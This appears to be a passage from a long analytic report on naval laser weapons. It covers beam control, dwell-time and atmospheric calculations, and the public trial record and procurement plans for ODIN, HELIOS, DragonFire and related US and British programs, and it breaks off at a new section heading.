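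Choosing a laser for a target takes more calculation than choosing a gun. Crews have long assigned guns and missiles largely by range. The American Society of Naval Engineers points out that a laser's usefulness also depends on the air, the dwell time, and the power and cooling available at that moment. *Increasing the kill effectiveness of High Energy Laser (HEL) Combat System* (Fiedler, 2015) describes a design in which software predicts the dwell time for each target before it schedules a weapon. The software starts from a baseline for that type of target and corrects for atmosphere, range and elevation. No operator could make these calculations for several tracks in the seconds available, so a laser adds to the software's work before firing.

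The next step is coarse tracking. A turret swings the telescope toward the radar's estimate of the target's position, and a camera with a fairly wide view finds the target. The view has to be wide because a radar error of a tenth of a degree is almost nine meters at five kilometers. Once the target is in the picture, the system zooms in while keeping it centered. *Removing Orbital Debris with Lasers* (2011) proposes the same procedure, over much greater distances, for a laser that would push space junk out of orbit. The camera would start with a circle three kilometers across and narrow it to 100 meters before changing to a finer mode.

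In fine tracking, the target is large enough in the picture for software to follow its outline or a particular feature. An operator or a program can then select an aimpoint, which on a drone might be the camera, the engine or the root of a wing. The magnified picture also helps identify the target because it shows the target's shape, whereas a radar track gives mainly position and motion.

The beam comes on once a person or a preset rule has authorized the shot and the system has checked that no aircraft or satellite lies behind the target. An operator can still switch the beam off while it is on the target, but cannot stop a RAM after launch.

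Kill assessment starts while the beam is still on. In Fiedler's design, the system looks for visible damage and for a change in the target's motion, and compares both with the predicted dwell time. It then continues the engagement or releases the laser for the next target. In a simulation with 50 random threats, this assessment raised the laser's efficiency by more than the project's goal of 25%. This was a student project using open-source figures, so the percentage deserves little weight. But the reason for the gain is sound, because a laser without kill assessment has to keep firing for a fixed, cautious time, even if the target is already falling.

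Turning to the next target takes several more seconds, according to the Congressional Research Service. The turret has to swing around, and coarse and fine tracking start again.

### Why a machine has to hold the beam

From five kilometers away, a spot five centimeters wide covers an angle of 10 microradians, or about six ten-thousandths of a degree. If the ship rolls one degree and nothing corrects for it, the beam moves 87 meters at that distance. A missile crossing at 300 meters per second travels the width of the spot in one six-thousandth of a second. A person needs roughly a fifth of a second to react to anything on a screen, and in that time the missile travels 60 meters.

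"You're shooting from one moving target to another," DeYoung of Boeing told Defense Media Network. Boeing's systems are meant to hold the beam on a spot the size of a dime.

Several layers of automatic correction keep the beam on the target. Motors turn the whole telescope on two axes to follow the large movements of ship and target. Inside, a small, fast-tilting mirror corrects the smaller errors that the motors are too slow to remove. Some designs also send a second, gyroscopically steadied laser through the same optics to measure how much the system's own mirrors are shaking.

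Engineers call the remaining shake jitter. It comes from engines, cooling equipment, sound and the heating of the optics. *Effects of Relative Platform and Target Motion on Propagation of High Energy Lasers* (Emir, 2016), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, gives typical jitter as a few microradians. Jitter of five microradians moves the beam about 2.5 centimeters off its aim point at a range of five kilometers, so jitter alone spreads the beam over a circle about five centimeters across.

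Unless something re-aims the beam, it wanders over the target's surface and spreads its heat over a large area instead of concentrating it on a small one, according to Seapower's *NPS Develops AI Solution to Automate Drone Defense with High Energy Lasers*. The Naval Postgraduate School finished a $3 million laboratory testbed for this problem in 2016, according to the U.S. Navy. The testbed combines acquisition, tracking, pointing and correction for the atmosphere. In January 2025 Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, who commanded the Navy's surface forces, still listed tracking, cluttered backgrounds and beam control among the "hard, technical challenges" for lasers, according to *Surface Navy 2025* (Fabey, 2025).

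"Manual" control of a laser can therefore mean only that a person picks the target, and perhaps the aimpoint, and gives the order to fire. The machine steers the beam in every mode, just as it aims the gun on Phalanx.

### How long the beam must stay on

Three textbook relations give a first estimate of the dwell time:

spot width ≈ range × angular spread of the beam

irradiance = laser power × transmission / spot area

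dwell time = energy needed per unit area / (irradiance × fraction absorbed)

Irradiance is the power that lands on each square centimeter. Transmission is the fraction of the light that gets through the air.

The angular spread has several causes. Light spreads out by itself, and does so less if it leaves from a wider mirror. A real laser also spreads more than a perfect one. Engineers express the difference as beam quality, and a laser with a beam quality of 2 makes a spot twice as wide as the laws of optics require. Jitter and turbulence widen the spot further. Emir combines the contributions as

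w² = w²(jitter) + w²(diffraction) + w²(turbulence),

where w is the radius of the spot and diffraction is the natural spreading, including the laser's imperfections. Because the terms are squared, the largest one dominates. A finer laser therefore brings little benefit on a mount that shakes.

Suppose a 60-kilowatt laser fires through air that transmits 70% of its light, making a spot five centimeters across on a sheet of aluminum three millimeters thick. By Emir's figures, melting through the sheet takes 784 joules per square centimeter, and aluminum absorbs about 20% of the light that hits it.

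- The power that arrives is 60 × 0.7 = 42 kilowatts.
- The spot covers 19.6 square centimeters, so the irradiance is about 2.1 kilowatts per square centimeter, some 20,000 times as intense as bright sunlight.
- The metal absorbs a fifth of that, or about 430 watts per square centimeter.
- The dwell time is 784 / 430, or about 1.8 seconds.

If haze halves the transmission, the dwell time doubles to 3.7 seconds. Doubling the range has a larger effect because the spot becomes twice as wide, covering four times the area, and the light crosses twice as much air. If 70% of the light gets through the original distance, 70% of that, or 49%, gets through the doubled distance, and the dwell time rises almost sixfold, to 10.5 seconds.

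But the estimate so far ignores the heat that leaks into the surrounding metal. For the five-centimeter spot, Emir's formula puts this loss at about 3.5 of the 8.4 kilowatts the metal absorbs. The loss has little effect when the beam is strong, but it determines the outcome when the beam is weak.

| Conditions | Power arriving | Spot width | Dwell, no heat loss | Dwell, with heat loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
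| Starting case | 42 kW | 5 cm | 1.8 s | 3.2 s |
| Haze halves transmission | 21 kW | 5 cm | 3.7 s | 23 s |
| Range doubles | 29 kW | 10 cm | 10.5 s | Never melts through |

In the last case, the metal around the spot carries heat away faster than the beam supplies it. The formula somewhat overstates this loss because it applies the full loss from the start, while the metal is still cool. The true figures probably lie between the two columns. Even so, a modest change in weather or distance can make a three-second shot fail. A sheet one millimeter thick, which is closer to the thickness of a light drone's skin, melts in all three cases, after about 0.7, 1.7 and 6 seconds.

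Dwell time also depends on other assumptions. Emir's own simulations assume that the target absorbs 15% of the light instead of 20%, which alone would lengthen the starting dwell time from 1.8 to 2.4 seconds. Naval Gazing's blog post *Lasers at Sea Part 2* estimates that a 60-kilowatt laser would drill at least ten centimeters per second at ranges up to a kilometer or two, about 60 times the rate in the starting case. The estimate is higher mainly because it assumes the smallest spot that optics allow, which the post describes as unlikely. Spot size, range and material largely determine dwell time, so a figure quoted without them is incomplete.

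### What the air does to the beam

Air removes light from the beam by absorbing it and by scattering it in other directions. Physicists describe the combined loss with Beer's law,

P = P₀ e^(−εR),

where P₀ is the power that leaves the ship, R is the distance, and ε measures how murky the air is.

Water vapor and carbon dioxide absorb the near-infrared light these lasers produce, and sea air contains a lot of water vapor. Nitrogen and oxygen, which make up 99% of the atmosphere, absorb almost none of it. Absorption drops sharply at certain wavelengths. O'Rourke lists 1.045 and 1.62 micrometers among these "sweet spots," and designers try to build lasers that emit close to one. The air also scatters the light, mostly because of small particles such as salt, dust and smoke. In heavy rain or fog, a laser may not work at all, so a ship can't rely on it as its only defense.

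A ship is also a poor place to fire a laser from because the beam has to pass through a thin layer of air just above the sea. Temperature and wind change steeply with height in this layer, and turbulence and the loss of light change with them, according to *Atmospheric characterization for high-energy laser beam propagation in the maritime environment* (2004). The beam soon climbs out of the layer when aimed at a high-flying drone but stays in it all the way to a sea-skimming missile.

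Turbulence breaks the laser's spot into patches. Pockets of warmer and cooler air bend light by slightly different amounts, which is why stars twinkle, and parts of a wide beam fall out of step with one another. In Emir's example, the light stays in step only across a width of 12.5 centimeters over a five-kilometer path, less than half the width of a 30-centimeter beam. If the turbulence is ten times stronger, that width shrinks to about three centimeters. In one set of simulations, strong turbulence cut the peak irradiance to less than a tenth of its value in nearly still air.

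Adaptive optics can undo part of this. Sensors measure how the air has distorted light from a reference point, and a computer bends a flexible mirror or plate to distort the beam in the opposite way before it leaves the ship. The reference can be laser light reflected from the target itself. *Removing Orbital Debris with Lasers* gives the rate of correction as about 1,000 times a second, so this is another part of the engagement that only a machine can do. Adaptive optics can't recover light that the air has absorbed or scattered.

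Absorbed light also heats the air along the beam. Warm air is less dense and bends light less, so the heated path acts like a weak lens and spreads the beam, an effect called thermal blooming. A crosswind reduces blooming by replacing the warm air with cooler air. The beam then bends toward the wind, and its spot becomes a crescent.

Blooming worsens with higher laser power and greater absorption by the air, and lessens with a faster crosswind or a wider beam. Emir combines these factors in a distortion number, and blooming becomes serious when the number passes about 25. For a 100-kilowatt laser firing over five kilometers, the number is 465 in a crosswind of three meters per second and 279 in one of five. Because the number is inversely proportional to wind speed, lowering it to 25 would take a crosswind of about 56 meters per second, well above hurricane force.

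Past a certain power, which depends on the weather and the wavelength, a stronger laser heats the air so much that less light reaches the aimpoint. The best power and wavelength depend on all of these effects, which Sprangle, Penano and Hafizi (2007) modeled jointly for sea, desert, rural and city air in *Propagation of High Energy Laser Beams in Various Environments*.

### Targets that fly straight at the ship

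A crossing target reduces blooming because the beam keeps moving into fresh air as it swings to follow the target, just as if a wind were blowing. If a missile crosses at 300 meters per second five kilometers away, the beam sweeps sideways at 60 meters per second at a point one kilometer from the ship. The effect is weaker close to the ship, and at 100 meters the beam sweeps at only six meters per second. Blooming there also degrades the beam more, because the light has farther to spread afterwards.

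When an attacker is on a collision course, its direction from the ship stays constant. The beam therefore points the same way for the whole dwell and keeps heating the same column of air, except for the air that wind and the ship's movement replace.

In one series of Emir's simulations, a ship moving at ten meters per second fired a 200-kilowatt laser, with a light wind blowing along the ship's line of travel. Raising the target's speed from 10 to 55 meters per second made the beam stronger on targets in nearly every direction, except along the line shared by ship, wind and target, where the beam did not improve at all. These results come from a simplified program, but a slower and more detailed one gave broadly similar results in the cases Emir compared.

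When a laser tracks a crossing target, the wind may blow in the same direction as the beam sweeps. At some distance from the ship, the air and the beam may then move together, so the same air stays in the beam. In the example of the crossing missile, a wind of six meters per second would create such a stagnation zone 100 meters from the ship. Penano, Sprangle and Hafizi found in *Propagation of High Energy Laser Beams Through Atmospheric Stagnation Zones* that these zones can greatly increase blooming.

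A head-on target does favor the defender in some ways. The telescope barely has to turn, and as the range closes, the spot shrinks and more of the light gets through. A captain with enough warning could also turn the ship so that its motion carries the beam sideways into cooler air. But the missile's wings and the sides of its body are nearly edge-on, so the laser can usually reach only the nose, which on many missiles is a cover made to withstand heat. The defender also has little time, since a missile flying at 300 meters per second covers three kilometers during a ten-second dwell.

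The laser also has to disable the missile well before it reaches the ship, because debris from a missile that breaks up close by can still hit the ship. The last stretch of the approach, where the beam is strongest, is therefore of limited use.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that guns or interceptor missiles might suit head-on targets better than lasers, and that most laser tests have used crossing targets. O'Rourke made the same remark about the tests in 2015, so it may be less true of recent ones, many of which are secret. If it still holds, the public record has a serious gap for point defense, because the successful shots are better evidence that a laser can protect a neighboring ship than that it can protect its own.

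### Observing, dazzling and destroying

Before the laser fires, its mount's telescope can help the crew watch a distant object and work out what it is. With the beam on, the crew can warn a target, temporarily blind its sensors, damage it slightly as a further warning, or disable it.

A laser dazzles a target by blinding or confusing its optical sensor without destroying the target. This takes far less power than melting metal because the sensor's lens gathers the light and focuses it on the detector. Dazzling is reversible if the sensor works again once the beam is turned off, but a stronger beam can permanently burn out the detector. An official of Lockheed Martin, which built the laser on USS Preble, said that an operator could aim at the optical sensor of a drone (UAV) or "bring the whole UAV down."

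A laser can defeat a weapon just by blinding its sensor, which Mark Gunzinger of the think tank CSBA called a "functional kill" in CSBA's *Army Boosting Laser Weapons Power Tenfold*. He doubted that 100 kilowatts could destroy a cruise missile in flight, but thought the same power or less might blind some weapons' sensors and make them miss.

But dazzling works only on targets that depend on optics, not on a missile that homes by radar or a drone that flies to a fixed position by satellite navigation. It also makes kill assessment harder, because a blinded drone may show neither of the usual signs, visible damage or a change of course. The crew then can't be sure the beam has worked, and may have to keep it on or use another weapon as well.

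### Beam power and type of target

Published estimates of the power needed for each kind of target differ, partly because they assume different ranges and beam qualities. The table compares O'Rourke's summary of Navy and industry views with figures from a Defense Department briefing in the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Directed Energy Weapons* (2024).

| Beam power | O'Rourke | Congressional Research Service, 2024 |
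|---|---|---|
| About 10 kW | Some fragile drones at short range | No figure |
| Tens of kW | More drones, some small boats | No figure |
| About 100 kW | Drones and boats, some rockets and shells | Drones, rockets and shells |
| Hundreds of kW | Crewed aircraft, some missiles | At about 300 kW, also small boats and crossing cruise missiles |
| 1 MW or more | Supersonic anti-ship missiles, ballistic missiles | Ballistic missiles and hypersonic weapons |

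The two columns differ most on small boats, which O'Rourke puts within reach of tens of kilowatts and the briefing puts at around 300 kilowatts. The 2024 report acknowledges that there is no consensus on exact power levels. A laser can also destroy a target in a test with less power than the table lists. In 2013 a 10-kilowatt laser destroyed eight small rockets at a range of 1.5 kilometers after keeping its beam on them for seconds, according to Laser Focus World's *Zapping rockets with 10 kW*.

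O'Rourke collected estimates from 2010 of the laser power needed to counter anti-ship cruise missiles, and they range widely. One Navy briefing gave more than 100 kilowatts for a laser with good beam quality against missiles on a crossing path. An industry briefing gave 300 kilowatts for subsonic missiles, and another Navy briefing gave a minimum of 500 kilowatts for missiles. The lowest figure applies only to crossing missiles, which are easier targets, so it is a poor guide to the power a ship needs to defend itself.

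A laser that can shoot down drones may still fail against these missiles. The propeller drones that an early Navy laser shot down in 2010 were about five feet long and flew at no more than 100 knots. Such a drone covers about half a kilometer in ten seconds, while a fast subsonic missile covers three kilometers. Many drones have thin or plastic skins and fall once they lose a wing or a motor. A missile is usually sturdier and is fast enough to coast some distance after the beam has burned a hole in it.

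A missile's designer can make it even harder to damage by adding shielding, a reflective surface or a coating that carries heat away as it burns off. At very high irradiance, vapor from the surface can form a cloud that absorbs the beam. Spinning the missile also helps by spreading the heat. On a missile 35 centimeters in diameter, a five-centimeter spot would heat a band more than a meter long, and the average heating at any one place would fall more than twentyfold. These measures add weight and cost, but an attacker with only a few expensive missiles might well accept both.

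In 2021, a Lockheed Martin manager said the company's 60-kilowatt laser could "put a hole" through drones, low-flying aircraft and, in some cases, missiles. Even if so, a hole does not always stop a missile in time. In January 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote that lasers of 300 or 600 kilowatts, which the Navy wants for a proposed class of battleships, could counter at least some types of anti-ship cruise missile.

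## Shipboard lasers on trial and in service

The lasers navies have taken to sea so far are much weaker than the 300- or 600-kilowatt lasers the US Navy wants for its battleships. The most powerful one on an American destroyer produces about 60 kilowatts, and most destroyers with a laser can use it only to blind sensors. The lasers also differ in how closely they are connected to the ship's combat system. This matters for automation because a connected laser can receive a target's track directly from the combat system, while somebody has to point a standalone laser toward the target.

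Of the current lasers, ODIN, which is installed on eight American destroyers, is the least connected to its ship, and HELIOS, which is installed on one, is the most connected. Britain's DragonFire ranks between them for now because its makers have promised to connect it to a warship but have not yet installed it on one.

### Prototypes on USS Ponce and USS Portland

The US Navy tested a 30-kilowatt prototype called the Laser Weapon System (LaWS) against drones between 2009 and 2012, first on land and then at sea. In 2012 it mounted a LaWS on the flight deck of the destroyer USS Dewey, then removed it after the tests. In trials that ended in 2011, a different prototype aboard a Navy ship engaged a small boat.

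In August 2014 the Navy installed LaWS on USS Ponce, a converted amphibious ship that served as a floating base in the Persian Gulf. The Navy wanted to evaluate a laser against swarms of small boats and drones in waters where a crew might meet them. That December the Navy declared the laser "operational," according to the Congressional Research Service. Ponce stayed in the Gulf until September 2017 and left service the next month. The Navy then removed the laser and planned to refurbish it for land tests of its successor, HELIOS.

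It was generous to call LaWS, the laser on Ponce, "operational" when it was a single prototype. The crew had it in a dangerous area for about three years, which is more than most experimental weapons achieve, but the Navy didn't equip other ships with it. In January 2024 Rear Admiral Fred Pyle, who oversaw the development of such weapons, reminded reporters of the laser on Ponce and added, "We're still working on that technology."

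In 2015 the Department of Defense chose Northrop Grumman to build the next prototype, the Laser Weapon System Demonstrator, with a planned beam of up to 150 kilowatts, five times the power of LaWS. The Navy installed it on the amphibious ship USS Portland in the fall of 2019. On May 16, 2020, the ship's crew used it to disable a drone at sea.

One drone is a modest result for a laser of that size, because LaWS had shot down drones a decade earlier. The test is good evidence that a much larger laser can work aboard a ship, but weaker evidence that the extra power achieves anything new. The Navy began removing the laser in early 2023. HELIOS drew on work on both prototypes.

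### ODIN, a standalone dazzler

ODIN, short for Optical Dazzling Interdictor, Navy, blinds the cameras of drones that are watching a ship. This protects the ship indirectly, because a blinded drone can't easily report the ship's position to whoever is aiming the missiles.

The commander of the Pacific Fleet had asked for a way to counter surveillance drones, and the Navy approved ODIN in early 2017 as an urgent need. Navy engineers at Dahlgren, Virginia, designed and built the laser. About two and a half years after the approval, they installed the first one on Dewey, the destroyer that had tested LaWS. Rear Admiral Seiko Okano said in 2021 that doing the work inside the government had helped the Navy move fast. All eight units are now in use.

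The Navy has said little about what ODIN can do. When the first installation became public, Navy spokesman Captain Danny Hernandez said the laser could "temporarily degrade intelligence-gathering capabilities" of drones, but gave no information about its power. The Congressional Research Service has collected official statements and press reports on ODIN over several years, but its account contains no trial results and no figures on how many drones ODIN has dazzled, from how far away, or how often the dazzling failed.

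ODIN is a bolt-on weapon that is not deeply connected to the ship's central computers. Okano said the eight destroyers would test the whole engagement sequence. In the press account of the interview, that sequence begins with a sailor detecting and then targeting a drone. Phalanx has done both jobs by itself since 1980. If the account is accurate, ODIN is less automated than the gun in the steps before firing, though it is four decades newer. The account is brief, however, and software must still make the fine adjustments that keep the beam on a moving camera.

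Okano did not expect the fleet to adopt ODIN widely in its present form. She said the Navy would move the dazzling function to HELIOS once crews had fully tested it. Consistent with that plan, the Navy has stopped funding ODIN from its research budget and now pays to keep the eight existing units working.

### Reports of combat use against Iran

Some reports in 2026 suggested that American ships had used lasers in combat against Iran during Operation Epic Fury. ODIN's presence in the operation is documented, but its use is not confirmed.

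A picture of the ODIN mount on a destroyer near Iran is weak evidence that the laser was used there, because ODIN goes wherever its ship goes. The destroyers also carried missiles and guns that could deal with the same drones.

However, the lack of confirmation isn't strong evidence that crews left ODIN switched off. A missile hit causes an explosion and leaves wreckage, but a dazzled drone may fly on undamaged, and only an Iranian operator whose picture has gone white may notice. The Navy would also have good reason to keep a success secret, because an opponent who knew that a laser had blinded the camera could fit a filter or switch to another kind of sensor.

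Even a confirmed case would show only that a crew had blinded a drone's camera in wartime, not that a stronger laser could shoot a drone down.

The war affected the argument for lasers in another way. Ceder (2026), in *Faster fielding of laser weapons key to future fights*, writes that the American military used up a significant part of its missile interceptor stock against Iranian missiles and drones. Keller (2026), in *The US Navy is full speed ahead on building a laser fleet*, suggests that the operation may have strengthened the case for lasers. A missile shortage is a sound reason to want another weapon, but it doesn't show that lasers work.

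### DragonFire

DragonFire is a British laser in the 50-kilowatt class, built by the missile maker MBDA with Leonardo and QinetiQ. Leonardo supplies the beam director, which aims the beam, according to the British government's *Boost for armed forces as new laser weapon takes down high-speed drones* (2025). The system combines several laser beams into one stronger beam by keeping their light waves in step, a technique called coherent beam combining.

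Its developers have tested it in stages since the program began in 2017. Naval News' *UK Contracts for DragonFire Naval Laser Capability* gives the sequence:

- In 2021 they used a low-power laser to find out whether the system could track a target.
- In 2022 they fired a high-power laser, including at targets below the horizon, which have land or sea behind them.
- In 2023 they fired above the horizon, with only sky, and perhaps an aircraft or satellite, behind the target.
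- Earlier in 2025, at Porton Down in southern England, the system detected and tracked large numbers of small drones, some of them maneuvering at high speed.
- In October 2025, at a test range in the Hebrides, off the west coast of Scotland, it tracked and shot down larger drones above the horizon for the first time.

Some of the drones in the Hebrides could fly at 650 kilometers an hour, or about 180 meters per second. That is more than three times the top speed of the propeller drones that LaWS shot down in 2010, and about 60% of the speed quoted for a Houthi cruise missile. The Royal Navy (2025) described the targets as "flying at high speeds" and called the result a first for the United Kingdom. Neither account gives the drones' speed when the laser hit them.

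These trials are among the best public evidence that a laser of moderate power can bring down something faster than a propeller drone. However, the published accounts omit most of the information needed to judge the weapon as a ship defense, including the range, the dwell time, the number of failed attempts, and whether the drones flew toward the laser or across its field of view.

The Royal Navy gives one accuracy figure for DragonFire, saying it can hit a £1 coin, about 2.3 centimeters wide, from a kilometer away. At five kilometers, the same angle covers about 12 centimeters, more than twice the width of the five-centimeter spot in the dwell-time example. The accuracy is therefore impressive at one kilometer but less so at five, unless it is better than the Navy's figure suggests. The figure also comes from a system that has not yet had to operate on a rolling deck.

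The tested version of DragonFire takes up the space of a 40-foot shipping container. Julia Warren, MBDA's chief engineer, said the shipboard version would have to fit into half that length. It must also be tougher, to survive at sea.

MBDA plans to integrate the laser into the ship's combat management system, the British name for a combat system. Warren also said the company was increasing automation so that one operator in the operations room could control the laser during a busy engagement. She wanted the procedures to resemble those that crews already use for missiles and guns.

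DragonFire is supposed to become more automated as it moves from the test range to the ship, because a warship can't spare a team of engineers to run it. The public plans don't specify which steps the software will take over, or whether the ship's radar will send tracks directly to the laser, as Aegis does for HELIOS. According to *UK official fails to confirm 2027 timeline for Type 45 lasers* (Thomas, 2026), details of the integration were still unclear in July 2026.

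The first ships may get less than the full design. The Ministry of Defence is buying what it calls a "minimum deployable capability," which, according to UK Defence Journal's *Britain confirms plan to put laser weapons on warships*, means introducing the weapon earlier in a limited form. The ministry could reasonably leave some of the integration for later, though no public document shows that it has decided to.

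In 2025 the British government committed to putting DragonFire on four ships by 2027, but the contract that the ministry announced on November 20 covered only two. Both were Type 45 destroyers, the Royal Navy's main air-defense ships, and the first installation was due in 2027, five years ahead of the original schedule. The contract was worth £316 million. A tender notice in June had offered up to £240 million for the first two ships, according to UK Defence Journal. The contract was about a third more, although the two figures may not cover the same work. Luke Pollard, the minister responsible, promised that two more ships would follow.

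The laser would join these ships' existing weapons, which include long-range Sea Viper missiles, guns and Phalanx. Pollard said that DragonFire "doesn't replace missiles."

The government repeated the 2027 date in March 2026, according to Army Recognition's *UK confirms DragonFire laser weapon deployment on Type 45 air defense destroyers*. In July, a minister declined to confirm that date, although the government's investment plan still gave it as "from 2027." The minister put funding for lasers and similar weapons at £490 million. DE&S, the ministry's procurement agency, had earlier described plans to spend nearly £1 billion on them during the current Parliament.

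Reports published that fall gave different dates for DragonFire's entry into service. Fox and Lion's *UK Declines to Give Ukraine a Role in DragonFire Laser* (2026), summarizing a British report from October, gives the late 2020s. Servaes's *UK Eyes Ground-Based Role for DragonFire Laser Weapon After Counter-Drone Naval Trials* (2026) still gave 2027 in November.

On November 28, 2026, the Telegraph reported that the government had cut the number of DragonFire systems from four to two. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Британия вдвое сократила заказ на лазерное оружие для ВМС* (2026), which relays the story, attributes the cut to a defense budget shortfall. According to the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA's *Британія вдвічі скоротила замовлення на лазерні системи DragonFire* (2026), ministry sources told the Sun that the lasers would not be ready before 2028 and that the budget had fallen from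 about £1 billion to £500 million.

These secondhand reports trace back to unnamed officials, but they are probably right about the money, since the minister's figure in July was already close to £500 million. The cut is also smaller than it sounds, because the ministry had contracted for only two systems and seems to have dropped the other two, which Pollard had promised.

The delay may also be small. Scott's *MBDA to deliver DragonFire LDEW for RN Type 45 destroyers* reports that the contract runs for 29 months, into the spring of 2028. Workers could install the first laser in late 2027, and the crew could still need months of trials before using it. But if the reports are correct, the Royal Navy will have at most two ships with a working laser in 2028, after planning for four in 2027.

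### HELIOS

HELIOS (High-Energy Laser with Integrated Optical-dazzler and Surveillance) is the laser most closely tied to a ship's combat system. It combines a 60-kilowatt beam for destroying drones and small boats, a weaker beam for dazzling, and a telescope for watching distant objects. Its maker, Lockheed Martin, says the power could grow to 150 kilowatts.

The U.S. Navy ordered two HELIOS lasers in 2018 for $150 million, one for a destroyer and one for testing on land. The destroyer, USS Preble, was still the only ship with HELIOS in early 2026.

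Unlike ODIN, HELIOS is integrated with the Aegis combat system, which can send it a target's track and receive the view from its telescope. Okano said the integration made HELIOS harder to install than ODIN but more capable.

The Navy and Lockheed first tested the connection on land, at Wallops Island in Virginia. In October 2021, HELIOS used a track from Aegis to fire at a target there that Tyler Griffin, a Lockheed official, described as "challenging" and "high-speed." Griffin considered the test a sign that HELIOS had basic abilities against harder threats, but the published account doesn't identify the target or report whether the beam destroyed it. The test is good evidence that the handover from radar to laser works, but much weaker evidence of what the laser can then do to a fast target.

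The first known success at sea came in 2024, when Preble shot down at least one drone. DOT&E disclosed the shootdown in its annual report the following January, according to TWZ's *USS Preble Used HELIOS Laser To Zap Four Drones In Expanding Testing*.

In the fall of 2025, Preble brought down four drones in a Navy demonstration at sea. Jim Taiclet, Lockheed's chief executive, announced the result to investors in early 2026. Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, the commander of the Navy's surface forces, had mentioned the trial a few weeks earlier but said only that it was successful and had "paved the way for future laser weapons systems."

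Four drones are a clear advance on one. How much of an advance depends on details that neither Lockheed nor the Navy has released:

- how far away the drones were;
- how long the beam had to stay on each one;
- how quickly the laser moved from one target to the next;
- how the drones were flying.

The time between targets is especially important because a laser can engage only one at a time. It is unclear from the public statements whether the four drones arrived together, which would resemble a small saturation attack, or one by one over an afternoon, which would be closer to repeating the 2024 test four times.

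Taiclet also said that HELIOS had knocked an "incoming" drone out of the sky. Read literally, "incoming" means that the drone was flying toward the ship, the case with the least public evidence. But as an executive speaking to investors, he may well have meant any hostile drone, and TWZ lists the drones' flight paths as unknown.

The Navy's plans for HELIOS after these tests are uncertain. Lockheed's contract included options for up to nine, but Congress barred the Navy from buying more than one a year until it explained its purchasing strategy. According to the Navy's budget request for fiscal year 2026, testing and support for the laser were to end in September 2025, around the time of the four-drone trial. In 2021, Okano said it was too soon to know whether HELIOS could defend against cruise missiles or would be a step toward a laser that could, and the trials since then have not publicly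 settled the question.

### Lasers meant to stop missiles

The Navy has come closer to shooting down a cruise missile in a land test of another Lockheed laser, the Layered Laser Defense. In February 2022, at White Sands in New Mexico, it disabled a drone that imitated a subsonic cruise missile. The Navy had never done this with an electrically powered laser. The beam appears to have hit the engine, which began to smoke, and the drone came down by parachute.

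The Congressional Research Service quotes an account of the test that describes the drone as "flying by." This suggests a crossing target, so the test provides little evidence of how the laser would perform against a missile coming straight at the ship.

The Navy had planned to take a 150-kilowatt version to sea on USS Little Rock, a littoral combat ship. But in 2022 the laser was still firing from the ground in the desert, and the Navy had no plan to put it into service.

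A separate project, the High Energy Laser Counter-ASCM Program (HELCAP), is aimed at anti-ship cruise missiles (ASCMs). In its budget request for fiscal year 2026, the Navy wrote that HELCAP had developed a laser source "capable of ASCM defeat." The source only produces the light, and the Navy was still working on the optics that aim it and on correcting for the atmosphere. It planned a series of tests against stand-ins for real missiles.

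The trials with published results can be set side by side:

| Date | Laser | Place | Target | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | Laser Weapon System Demonstrator | At sea, USS Portland | One drone | Disabled |
| October 2021 | HELIOS | Wallops Island | One fast target | Beam fired, outcome not given |
| February 2022 | Layered Laser Defense | White Sands | Drones, some imitating cruise missiles | Tracked or shot down |
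| 2024 | HELIOS | At sea, USS Preble | At least one drone | Shot down |
| Fall 2025 | HELIOS | At sea, USS Preble | Four drones | Shot down |
| October 2025 | DragonFire | Hebrides range | Drones capable of 650 km/h | Shot down |

In published trials, lasers have been tested against targets known to be fast only at test ranges, where the laser has a steady base and its operators can usually wait for suitable weather. The published successes at sea are against drones of unstated speed. The Navy may have shot down faster targets from ships in secret.

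### American plans for the fleet

In January 2026, Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, told reporters that his goal was for directed energy (mainly lasers and high-power microwaves) to be "the first solution" for any threat within a ship's line of sight. He said "point defense needs to shift to directed energy," which would leave more room on ships for offensive missiles. At the same conference, McLane spoke of "a laser on every ship."

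Caudle went further in a September message to the fleet, according to Ceder. "The question is no longer whether these systems work," he wrote, but how quickly the Navy can get them to sailors.

The trials support that statement for some drones but not for cruise missiles, because no navy has publicly shown a shipboard laser stopping one. Not long before, the Navy's leaders were much less confident. In January 2025 Caudle, who then commanded the Atlantic fleet forces, said the service should be "embarrassed" that it had experimented with lasers since the Reagan administration and still had none ready for wide use against missiles. That April, Admiral James Kilby, the acting head of the Navy, said of lasers, "I'm not ready to go all in yet on buying these things." He first wanted to be fairly sure of how they would perform in combat.

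Caudle's tone may have changed partly because of the four-drone trial, which took place between his two sets of remarks. His new job may be another reason, since an officer who runs the Navy can push for lasers instead of complaining that others haven't delivered them.

Judged by its funding rather than its speeches, the Navy's commitment to shipboard lasers is weak. It calls ODIN, HELIOS and HELCAP each a "non-program of record." A program of record has formally approved requirements and a place in the Pentagon's long-term budget. Without one, the Navy can build a few prototypes quickly, as it did with ODIN, but it has no set number to buy and no dependable funding for spare parts and training. Testing can also suffer, as it did when SeaRAM went onto destroyers.

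The Navy's published plans had also become less ambitious. An August 2022 chart included two successors to HELIOS and, later, a laser defense against anti-ship cruise missiles. A May 2024 chart omitted all three. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress ask whether the Navy had given up on these goals and, if so, why.

The Trump administration revived the goal in December 2025, when it announced proposed battleships that would each have two lasers of 300 or 600 kilowatts, as well as ODIN and HELIOS. But the Navy would not order the first ship until the early 2030s. The Congressional Research Service asks whether lasers of that power will be ready by then, or whether the Navy would have to add them after the ship enters service.

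Existing destroyers can't easily take such weapons. Pyle named space, weight, electrical power and cooling as the constraints. The radar on Flight III, the newest version of the Arleigh Burke class, uses most of the ship's spare electricity. Rear Admiral Ron Boxall said in 2019 that even to fit HELIOS on these ships, the Navy would have to remove something else or practice "very aggressive power management." Preble is an older Flight IIA ship. Putting a laser on every ship would therefore require changing the ships as well as buying more lasers.

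People have long joked that military lasers are always the same number of years away. Supporters reply that earlier programs failed because they were too ambitious, with megawatt lasers meant to hit targets tens or hundreds of miles away, whereas current ones need only tens or hundreds of kilowatts and a range of a few miles. That reply is fair for HELIOS and DragonFire but less convincing for the battleship, because Caudle has said that a one-megawatt laser would not be too much for the ship.

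The next public test of these ambitions may come in the summer of 2028, when the Pentagon expects to hold a directed-energy demonstration as part of a series of events for Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield (Keller, 2026, *The US military wants to showcase battle-ready laser weapons by 2028*).

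## How much time each weapon leaves for a decision

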